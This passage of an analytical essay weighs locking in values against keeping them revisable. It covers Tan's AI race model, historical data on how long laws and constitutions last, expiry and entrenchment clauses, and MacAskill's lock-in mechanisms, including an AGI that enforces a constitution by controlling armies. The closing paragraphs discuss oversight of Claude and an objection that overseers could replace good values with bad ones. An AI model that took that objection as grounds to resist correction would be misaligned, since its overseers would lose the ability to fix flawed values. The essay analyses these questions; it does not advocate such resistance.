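| Chance the change is right | Review correct 80% of the time | Review correct 95% of the time | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
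| 55% | 56% | 67% | 69% |
| 70% | 11% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 0% | 11% | 14% |
| 90% | 0% | 3% | 6% |

These limits depend heavily on confidence. People who are barely convinced should tolerate a large risk of takeover, but that tolerance should fall to almost none for people who are 90 percent sure. The limits don't depend on how long the change would last, because a longer future raises the value of the review and the harm of losing to the rival by the same proportion.

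This makes pre-emption an easy argument to abuse. Leaders who want to entrench their values have a reason to exaggerate the threat, and they don't need to exaggerate much. With the base figures, a government that estimates x at 15 percent when it is 5 percent will lock in its values and lose about 52 units by doing so.

The rival may be reasoning in the same way. Suppose two groups are each 70 percent sure of opposite values, and exactly one of them is right. Each year under the right values counts as 1 unit, and each year under the wrong ones as −1. If neither group locks anything in, no values are in force until a review in year 50, which has an 80 percent chance of picking the right ones for the remaining 950 years. By each group's own estimate, waiting is then worth 570 units, compared with 400 for locking in first and −400 for letting the other do so. If both try, each has an even chance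 of winning, so the expected value is 0. Both groups would rather wait if they trust each other. But if either thinks there is more than about a 30 percent chance that the other will try, it should try too. They could end up in a race that both wanted to avoid, even though one of them is 70 percent sure of the wrong values.

### Tan's model of the AI race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that competition can remove the value of waiting altogether. Two states are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The first to deploy is the leader and pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces value V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D. More time for safety research raises π, so waiting would teach the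 states something useful. Their payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect which the state prefers. The state prefers to lead whenever V is above I / [(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. But the leader expects a net gain only if V is above [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region" because a state in it will deploy despite expecting a net loss.

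With invented values of 0.8 for π, 10 for I and 0 for S, the thresholds for V are as follows.

| | Catastrophe costs each state 100 | Catastrophe costs each state 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The leader expects to gain | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| The two states together expect to gain | 62.5 | 512.5 |

A worse catastrophe makes the suicide region larger but doesn't deter anyone from racing. Tan predicts that even a limited AI disaster wouldn't slow the race, because the prize for winning would be as large as before. The states would have learned from the disaster but would still be unable to act on what they learned.

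Much of this follows from how Tan defines waiting. A state that doesn't deploy becomes the follower at once, and its rival deploys at the same level of risk. Suppose V is 20 and each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Leading is then worth −14 and following −20. But neither state loses anything if both hold back, so holding back is better than leading if there is more than a 30 percent chance that the rival will hold back too. If each state would lose 1,000, a 3 percent chance is enough, so a larger catastrophe does favour restraint when both states can hold back.

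Tan acknowledges a related result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race starts, whereas in a race already under way each side should expect the other to keep going. Tan also describes an earlier model by Weeds, in which rivals facing enough uncertainty may both hold back despite the threat of pre-emption, and leaves it to later research to calculate the value of the option to wait. So Tan's model shows what happens when a state is sure that its rival won't wait, but not how often that is true.

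The pressure to deploy first grows when a state believes it is more cautious than its rival. If it thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, going first is worth an extra tenth of D. When D is 100, this offsets the whole downside of deployment, so the state should deploy for any positive V. People who think their rivals' values are monstrous have a similar reason to act first.

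Unlike in Tan's race, the harm of being wrong doesn't cancel in a contest between groups with opposite values, because one group's mistake is the other's success. The harm from a blind spot that both groups share does cancel, since its victims will suffer whoever wins, and so neither group has any reason to slow down for their sake.

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is for a regulator to make the leader post a large sum that it would forfeit by deploying without a safety certificate. To match the interests of both states, the sum would have to be twice D. Tan admits no one could pay that if D meant global ruin, though a smaller sum would still help. The second remedy is to share the prize. With D at 100 in the example above, guaranteeing the follower 40 percent of V would raise the threshold for leading to 62.5, the level at which the two states together expect to gain. In a contest over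 values, the equivalent would be a guarantee that the losing side could keep living by its own values. The losers would have to believe that the winners couldn't withdraw it.

### The value of commitment

A guarantee of this kind is useful because it is hard to undo. Sunstein calls this "precommitment value" and treats it as a counterpart to option value. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would overpower his judgement. A constitution can bind a society in a similar way, and a firm commitment to respond to an attack can deter one.

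Ulysses was protecting himself against a foreseeable mistake, and reformers who fear mistaken repeal have a similar motive. His bonds were also temporary, since the crew untied him once the ship was past the Sirens. But promises, rights and treaties also let other people make plans, which is useful even if nobody's later judgement would be bad. A state will hesitate to scrap its weapons under a treaty that the other side can leave next week. Members of a persecuted religion might not register their names, even under a tolerant government, if the next one could use the list against them.

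In the base example, there is a 38 percent chance that people will repeal the change after the review. Someone who opened a business under the new law's protection shortly before the review would lose the whole investment on repeal. To break even on average, they would need to expect a profit of more than 61 percent if the law survives. If the law were permanent, any profit would be enough. Many worthwhile projects would never start under the provisional law, so a trial would make the reform look less valuable than it would be if people could rely on it.

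The 95-unit advantage of keeping the change open would disappear if permanence made a right change about 14 percent more valuable each year. But people rely on bad laws too. Slaveholders bought land and people expecting the law to keep protecting them, which gave them more to lose from abolition and more reason to fight it. If permanence magnifies the harm of a wrong change as much as the good of a right one, it has to add about 24 percent to both before locking the change in is better.

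Flexibility can also burden people who have no part in the decision. Sunstein gives the example of judges who rule narrowly, on the facts of a single case, so that they can settle the wider question later. Until they do, other people have to work out for themselves what the law requires. Sunstein doesn't conclude that firm rules are always better, because a commitment made to prevent one problem can create another that seems to require its own commitment.

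## What makes value changes hard to undo, and how to keep them open

About half of constitutions are gone within twenty years, even though they are harder to change than ordinary laws. By contrast, most state policies that narrowly passed in American referendums are still in force a century later.

### How long laws and constitutions last

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced what became of more than 800 policies that voters in American states had decided in referendums since 1900, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A policy that won 50.5 percent of the vote was probably no wiser or more popular than one that won 49.5 percent, so if the winners are in force more often decades later, the likely cause is the vote itself. After a hundred years, just under 80 percent of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of the narrow losers. Many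 of the losers passed at a later attempt within a few decades, but few did after that.

About half of the narrowly passed policies still in force after a century, then, would have been in force anyway. Even so, the effect of winning a vote lasts far longer than campaigners tend to assume. Charities that fund political campaigns often treat a win as bringing a policy forward by about five years, whereas Freitas-Groff thinks that passing a policy keeps it in place for at least 100 extra years on average.

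In the earlier model of adoption and repeal, the effects of decisions also fade too quickly to fit laws like these. Almost none of a decision's effect remains after a century in the model, whereas about 40 percent of the effect of these votes remained. To match that, the model's two yearly rates of change would have to add up to roughly 1 percent instead of 5.

Freitas-Groff found no evidence that people changed their minds after living under a policy, or that policies built up their own support. This counts against the worry that people approve of whatever they are used to, at least on the kinds of question that state referendums settle. The best-fitting explanation was that people stopped paying attention. Referendums take place when interest in a question is unusually high, and afterwards voters and politicians move on and the law stays as it is. Policies that were likely to attract more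 interest after the vote persisted less.

Many policies are in force, or not in force, for reasons unrelated to what voters now want. This makes it risky to rely on later correction, because neglect leaves bad laws in place as well as good ones. Such laws are easy to reverse in principle, but their mistakes are not very likely to be corrected.

Close votes are a special case. In Freitas-Groff's simulations, the effect after a century is about a quarter lower for proposals with more than 55 percent support, because popular policies tend to pass eventually. Failed tax measures and failed bills in Congress also often return in a weaker form.

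Constitutions usually last a much shorter time. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 constitutions from 1789 to 2006. They lasted 17 years on average, half had ended by 18 years, and only 19 percent could be expected to last 50. The same authors' later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of 19 years. Of the more than 900 constitutions written since the American one, only 14 have lasted 100 years, according to *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014).

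Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 percent for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend. People who can't adjust a rigid constitution tend to throw it out. Reformers who try to protect one provision by making the whole constitution hard to amend may therefore be putting that provision at risk. These estimates are correlational, though, and perhaps politicians who trust one another both choose easier amendment procedures and keep their constitutions longer.

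None of these figures measures how long values last. A new constitution may keep much of the old one. Across 92 features, replacements correlated at 0.53 with the texts they replaced. The Dominican Republic has written 29 constitutions since 1844, and Elkins and colleagues count its governments as authoritarian throughout. Chile kept General Pinochet's constitution, with significant amendments, after it returned to democracy. A text can also last longer than the values behind it. Alabama's constitution contained a ban on interracial marriage until 2000, although the Supreme Court had made such bans unenforceable in 1967.

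A coup more than doubles the risk that a constitution will end, whatever the constitution's merits, so the end of a constitution doesn't mean that people found a mistake in it. Freitas-Groff's best guess, held with a lot of uncertainty, is that culture is less persistent than policy.

### How values could come to last much longer

In the past, everyone who fought for a value eventually died, and nobody could be sure what the next generation would believe. William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the Forethought essay that also discussed American or Chinese dominance, that advanced AI could remove these limits. His most detailed example is a constitution enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI). Suppose that one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It could proceed in four steps:

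1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country directly. Or every military and police robot might obey the constitution, consult the AGI in disputes, and stop anyone from building robots that are loyal to something else.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy it.
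4. As the AGIs in daily use learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty.

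The history of written constitutions is only weak evidence against this. According to Elkins and colleagues, constitutions mostly end because a leader decides that breaking the rules is worth the risk, often in a war or other crisis. Whether the leader succeeds depends on whether judges, officials and citizens resist. An AGI that controlled the army could enforce the rules without relying on any of these people. But the plan depends on the first step, because if the training goes slightly wrong, the AGI will enforce a mistaken version of the constitution just as firmly. The fourth step won't catch the error, because the original AGI has it too.

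Very long lives could also make value changes hard to undo. Stalin's death in 1953 gave his successors a chance to change course. MacAskill imagines Stalin instead uploading his mind to a computer and staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. In a milder version, there is no dictator but people with power stop dying, so the values they hold during the transition to AGI could shape society for as long as they live.

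People could also design their successors. Most new minds after AGI will probably be AIs, and their makers will choose what those AIs want. A ruler who could create a loyal population wouldn't need to spy on it. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If it does, parents and companies that give new minds the prevailing morality could end moral progress without meaning any harm.

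The same technology might let people rewrite their own beliefs. A zealot could choose to be so certain of a religion that no evidence would ever count against it. MacAskill thinks ordinary people would face pressure too, since a community might expect its members to make themselves permanently incapable of holding views it finds abhorrent. Someone could also adopt a preference along with the desire to keep it, such as wanting to obey a particular teacher and to go on wanting this.

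These four mechanisms give people more control over the future. MacAskill also thinks fewer events will upset their plans. New inventions have often overturned old regimes, but there may eventually be little left to invent. Better forecasting would prevent many blunders and natural disasters. Conquest could also stop if defence becomes much easier than attack, which MacAskill thinks is plausible between star systems. If so, whoever settled a star system first could keep it indefinitely.

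A group needn't be able to do all this at the start. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenchment leads to a longer one. A world government that is secure for 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40. Seven such periods would take it past 1,200 years. But if it has a 90 percent chance of surviving each period, it has only a 48 percent chance of surviving all seven, and it will certainly fall eventually if that chance never improves. To last for ever, it must keep reducing its risk of failure. If that risk starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the chance of never failing is about 81 percent.

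MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. The figure is a personal judgement. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, a fall of a third in variance means the standard deviation falls by only about 18 percent.

The same figure can also describe very different situations. Suppose the future will be worth either +1 or −1, with equal chances. Expected variance falls by a third if this century has a one-in-three chance of settling the matter completely and otherwise changes nothing, which creates a substantial risk of a mistake that nobody can ever correct. It also falls by a third if this century is certain to shift the odds to 79 to 21 in one direction or the other, which is a large influence but leaves the outcome open.

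The main argument against expecting values to become fixed this century is that history has been in constant flux, and hardly anything people did to control the distant future has worked. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. The analogy shows that flux can end, but not that it will end soon. That depends on whether AI really does remove death, rebellion, accident and competition as sources of change. A sceptic can doubt that it will remove all of them, and if even one remains, values may keep changing.

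One of MacAskill's own examples supports both sides. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. That destruction of a rival view has lasted, but the Catholic Church lost its control over what Europeans believed less than two centuries later, when much of Europe turned to Protestantism.

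### Arrangements for reconsidering

The ways to make sure people can reconsider a value change differ in what starts a review, who decides, and what happens if nobody decides.

| Arrangement | What triggers a review | Who decides | What happens by default | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry clause | a date in the law | the legislature of the day | the law lapses | deadlock ends a good law, or renewal becomes routine |
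| Interim agreement | a duty to negotiate permanent terms | the members | the interim terms continue | members who benefit from them stall |
| Amendment procedure | a formal proposal | legislators, voters or both | the text stands | people discard a rigid text, or leaders exploit a flexible one |
| Local trial | different results in different places | each local government | each place keeps its own rule | places ignore the results, or a national law ends the variety |
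| Protected dissent | anyone who objects | whoever the critics can persuade | the rule stands | nobody listens, or nobody wants to object |

The classic case for expiry is Thomas Jefferson's letter to James Madison of September 1789. Jefferson held that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it as they like during their lives but can't bind those who come after. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half of all adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. After that, most of the people who had agreed to a law would be gone. He rounded this up and concluded that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". With modern lifespans, the same method would give a longer term.

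Jefferson anticipated the objection that later people are just as free if they can repeal a law. He wrote that this would be true if a majority could always get its way fairly, but that factions capture legislatures, bribery corrupts them, and representation is unequal. He concluded that a law that expires is easier to control than one that somebody has to repeal. Freitas-Groff's results support him, and also suggest that laws can stay in place because people forget about them, which Jefferson didn't mention.

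Madison replied politely and sceptically in February 1790. He argued that some debts, such as the cost of repelling an invasion, benefit people not yet born, so it is fair to leave them part of the bill. A constitution that ended every 19 years might leave a gap with no government, and it would lose the respect that comes with age. If property laws expired, owners would fight over what should replace them, and property would lose value as the expiry date approached.

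Madison also turned Jefferson's best argument against him, saying that the obstacles to repealing a bad law would make it equally hard to renew a good one. He preferred to assume that people consent to established laws unless they object. But he thought Jefferson's principle was useful in some cases and a healthy check on a generation that might unjustly burden its successors.

We can use the earlier model to compare review without a deadline to an expiry date. Supporters who are 70 percent sure of a change expect it to be worth 0.4 units a year if nobody reviews it, and 0.5 if people review it and are right 80 percent of the time. Suppose, as an invented figure, that people review the change only 30 percent of the time when there is no deadline. The change is then worth 0.43 units a year. An expiry date makes a review much more likely, but if the legislature is deadlocked, the change lapses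 and is worth nothing. Expiry therefore does better only if the legislature reaches a decision more than 86 percent of the time.

A third option is to require a vote by a certain date but let the law continue if no vote is held. If legislators hold the vote 90 percent of the time, this is worth 0.49 a year, compared with 0.45 for expiry. Expiry is the better default if the change would do more harm than good without a review. These figures also understate the case for expiry if, as Jefferson feared, a small faction can block the repeal of a bad law but couldn't win a vote to renew it.

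Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, used the third option. Its members weren't sure how to run such a project, so in August 1964 they signed an *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), negotiations on permanent terms began five years later, and those terms came into force four years after that. The satellites kept working under the interim terms until then. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary. But when an arrangement continues by default, those who benefit from it have little reason to replace it quickly.

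MacAskill proposes in the same Forethought essay that major new laws and institutions should need reauthorisation after a fixed time, such as 20 years. He thinks this is especially suitable for questions that nobody yet knows enough to decide well, such as the rights of AIs and the ownership of resources in space. If AI greatly speeds up events, 20 years might be far too long, so he suggests a law could instead expire after computers have done a certain amount of computation.

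Legislators can also remove an expiry clause. In 2001 the US Congress put expiry dates on sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent.

Amendment procedures depend on someone proposing a change. A high threshold protects good and bad provisions alike, so it helps correct mistakes only if mistaken repeals tend to have narrower support than justified ones. Norway's constitution of 1814 also requires a delay, since one parliament proposes an amendment and a parliament elected later must pass it by two-thirds. Voters can intervene before the decision, and a brief panic isn't enough to change the text.

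Ginsburg and Melton credit this flexibility for the constitution's survival. Norwegians have amended it 316 times, and some of those amendments corrected what now look like grave moral mistakes. The original text barred Jews from the country. Norway lifted that ban in 1851 and a ban on Jesuits in 1956.

Easy amendment can also weaken a constitution's limits on power. In the 1990s, presidents in Latin America had constitutions amended to lift term limits and help them win re-election. Elkins and colleagues regard such amendments as one reason flexible constitutions survive, since an ambitious president who can change the text doesn't need to discard it. In these cases, the constitution lasts longer because it no longer restrains the president.

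Local choice lets places try different policies without a national vote. When Americans repealed national Prohibition in 1933, they let each state decide, and Mississippi stayed dry until 1966. The other states could see the results of both policies. But local choice can also let a wrong continue. Northern states had abolished slavery decades before the Civil War, and southerners could see the results. The people who decided for the South were mostly those who benefited from slavery, and enslaved people had no vote. Seeing a better alternative helps only if the people harmed by the current rule have some say or can at least leave.

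Protected dissent requires the fewest resources of these arrangements, and the others depend on it. An expiry date leads to a real review only if somebody is free to argue against renewal. MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay on persistence that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to defend their views against opposing arguments. A dictator never has to hear opposing arguments. MacAskill suggests developing communication tools that are hard to censor even for a government with advanced AI.

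Freedom of speech doesn't make anyone listen, however, and Freitas-Groff's findings suggest that inattention is the usual obstacle. An expiry clause sets a date when legislators have to pay attention to critics. Successors designed to agree with their rulers would create a harder problem, because they could have complete freedom of speech and never use it to dissent. To preserve dissent, people might have to protect how new minds form their values. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may require new beings trained "without putting too heavy a thumb on the scales".

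### Protecting the means of correction

A majority that can change any law can also change the laws that would let later people correct its decisions. In March 1933 the German parliament used the constitution's amendment procedure to pass the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The act received the required two-thirds majority after the government had arrested or driven out many of its opponents.

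Article 79 of West Germany's 1949 Basic Law allows amendments by two-thirds of both houses, but forbids any that would affect certain principles, including human dignity, democracy, the rule of law and the division of the country into states. The Federal Constitutional Court decides whether an amendment goes too far, and if it does, the amendment is void. Ginsburg and Melton trace the idea back to Norway's constitution, which forbids amendments that alter its "spirit". Norway's clause is much vaguer, and it didn't stop Norwegians from turning a constitutional monarchy into a parliamentary system.

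The case for such clauses is that they make only a few things permanent to keep everything else open. In the earlier model, a society had nearly a one in five chance of locking in the wrong state within 1,000 years. A clause that made this ten times less likely would reduce the chance to about one in fifty.

But whoever writes the clause has to be right about what a country needs to correct its mistakes. Elections and free debate clearly qualify. Germany's division into states is harder to justify this way, since plenty of countries correct their mistakes without being divided like this. Human dignity is a substantive moral value, which Germans protected because they were sure of it, and had good reason to be. Each such addition brings the clause closer to ordinary entrenchment.

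Even the rules for elections can contain a moral mistake. In 1814 only property holders and civil servants could vote in Norway. If the country's founders had made their electoral rules unamendable to protect democracy, they would have permanently excluded women and most working men. A safer clause would protect people's ability to criticise and replace their rulers, and would let later generations extend that ability to more people but never withdraw it. Judges would still have to interpret the clause, and if they got it wrong, nobody could overrule them by amendment.

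Article 146 of the Basic Law does allow the German people to replace the protected principles, but only openly, by freely adopting a new constitution. The Basic Law then ceases to apply. It offers no protection against someone who ignores it altogether. An AGI of the kind MacAskill describes could enforce it by preventing anyone from cancelling elections, but would also make any flaw in the clause much harder to fix.

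In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill asks what to protect. Viatopia is his name for an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares reaching it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know which way to go. The long reflection, a period set aside for working out what is valuable, would be one version of viatopia.

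He contrasts the idea with two others. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but past utopias often look appalling to later generations. Others, following the philosopher Karl Popper, would solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill admires much about this approach, but thinks it gives too little guidance when superintelligent AI brings many huge problems at once. For example, it doesn't settle whether people should speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for wiser decisions.

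His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, very low risks of catastrophe, people who reflect on their values, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. A viatopia should also keep a wide variety of futures possible and be stable enough that its structures "cannot be easily overturned". These two aims conflict in the same way as the aims behind Germany's clause, because forbidding people to abandon viatopia closes off some futures.

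The proposal also assumes that people with different values can agree on whether a society is on track. Someone who believes that a religious text already describes the best society will see little point in stopping at an intermediate stage. Some items on the list could work against others, since new technology might let one group entrench itself before anyone has reflected much.

The AI company Anthropic faces a smaller version of this problem. The 2026 constitution for its AI model, Claude, says that Claude should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it during the current period of AI development, and should put this even above ethics. Anthropic's reason is that current models may do harm because of mistaken beliefs or flawed values, not that oversight ultimately matters more. A model with flawed values may sincerely think they are good, so someone else has to be able to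 step in. One objection is that the overseers can be wrong too. If Claude is right about a moral question and they are wrong, the rule helps them replace a good value with a bad one. Like any power of repeal, the power to correct Claude is worth having only if the people who use it are more likely to correct bad values than good ones, or if leaving a bad model uncorrected would be much worse than spoiling a good one.
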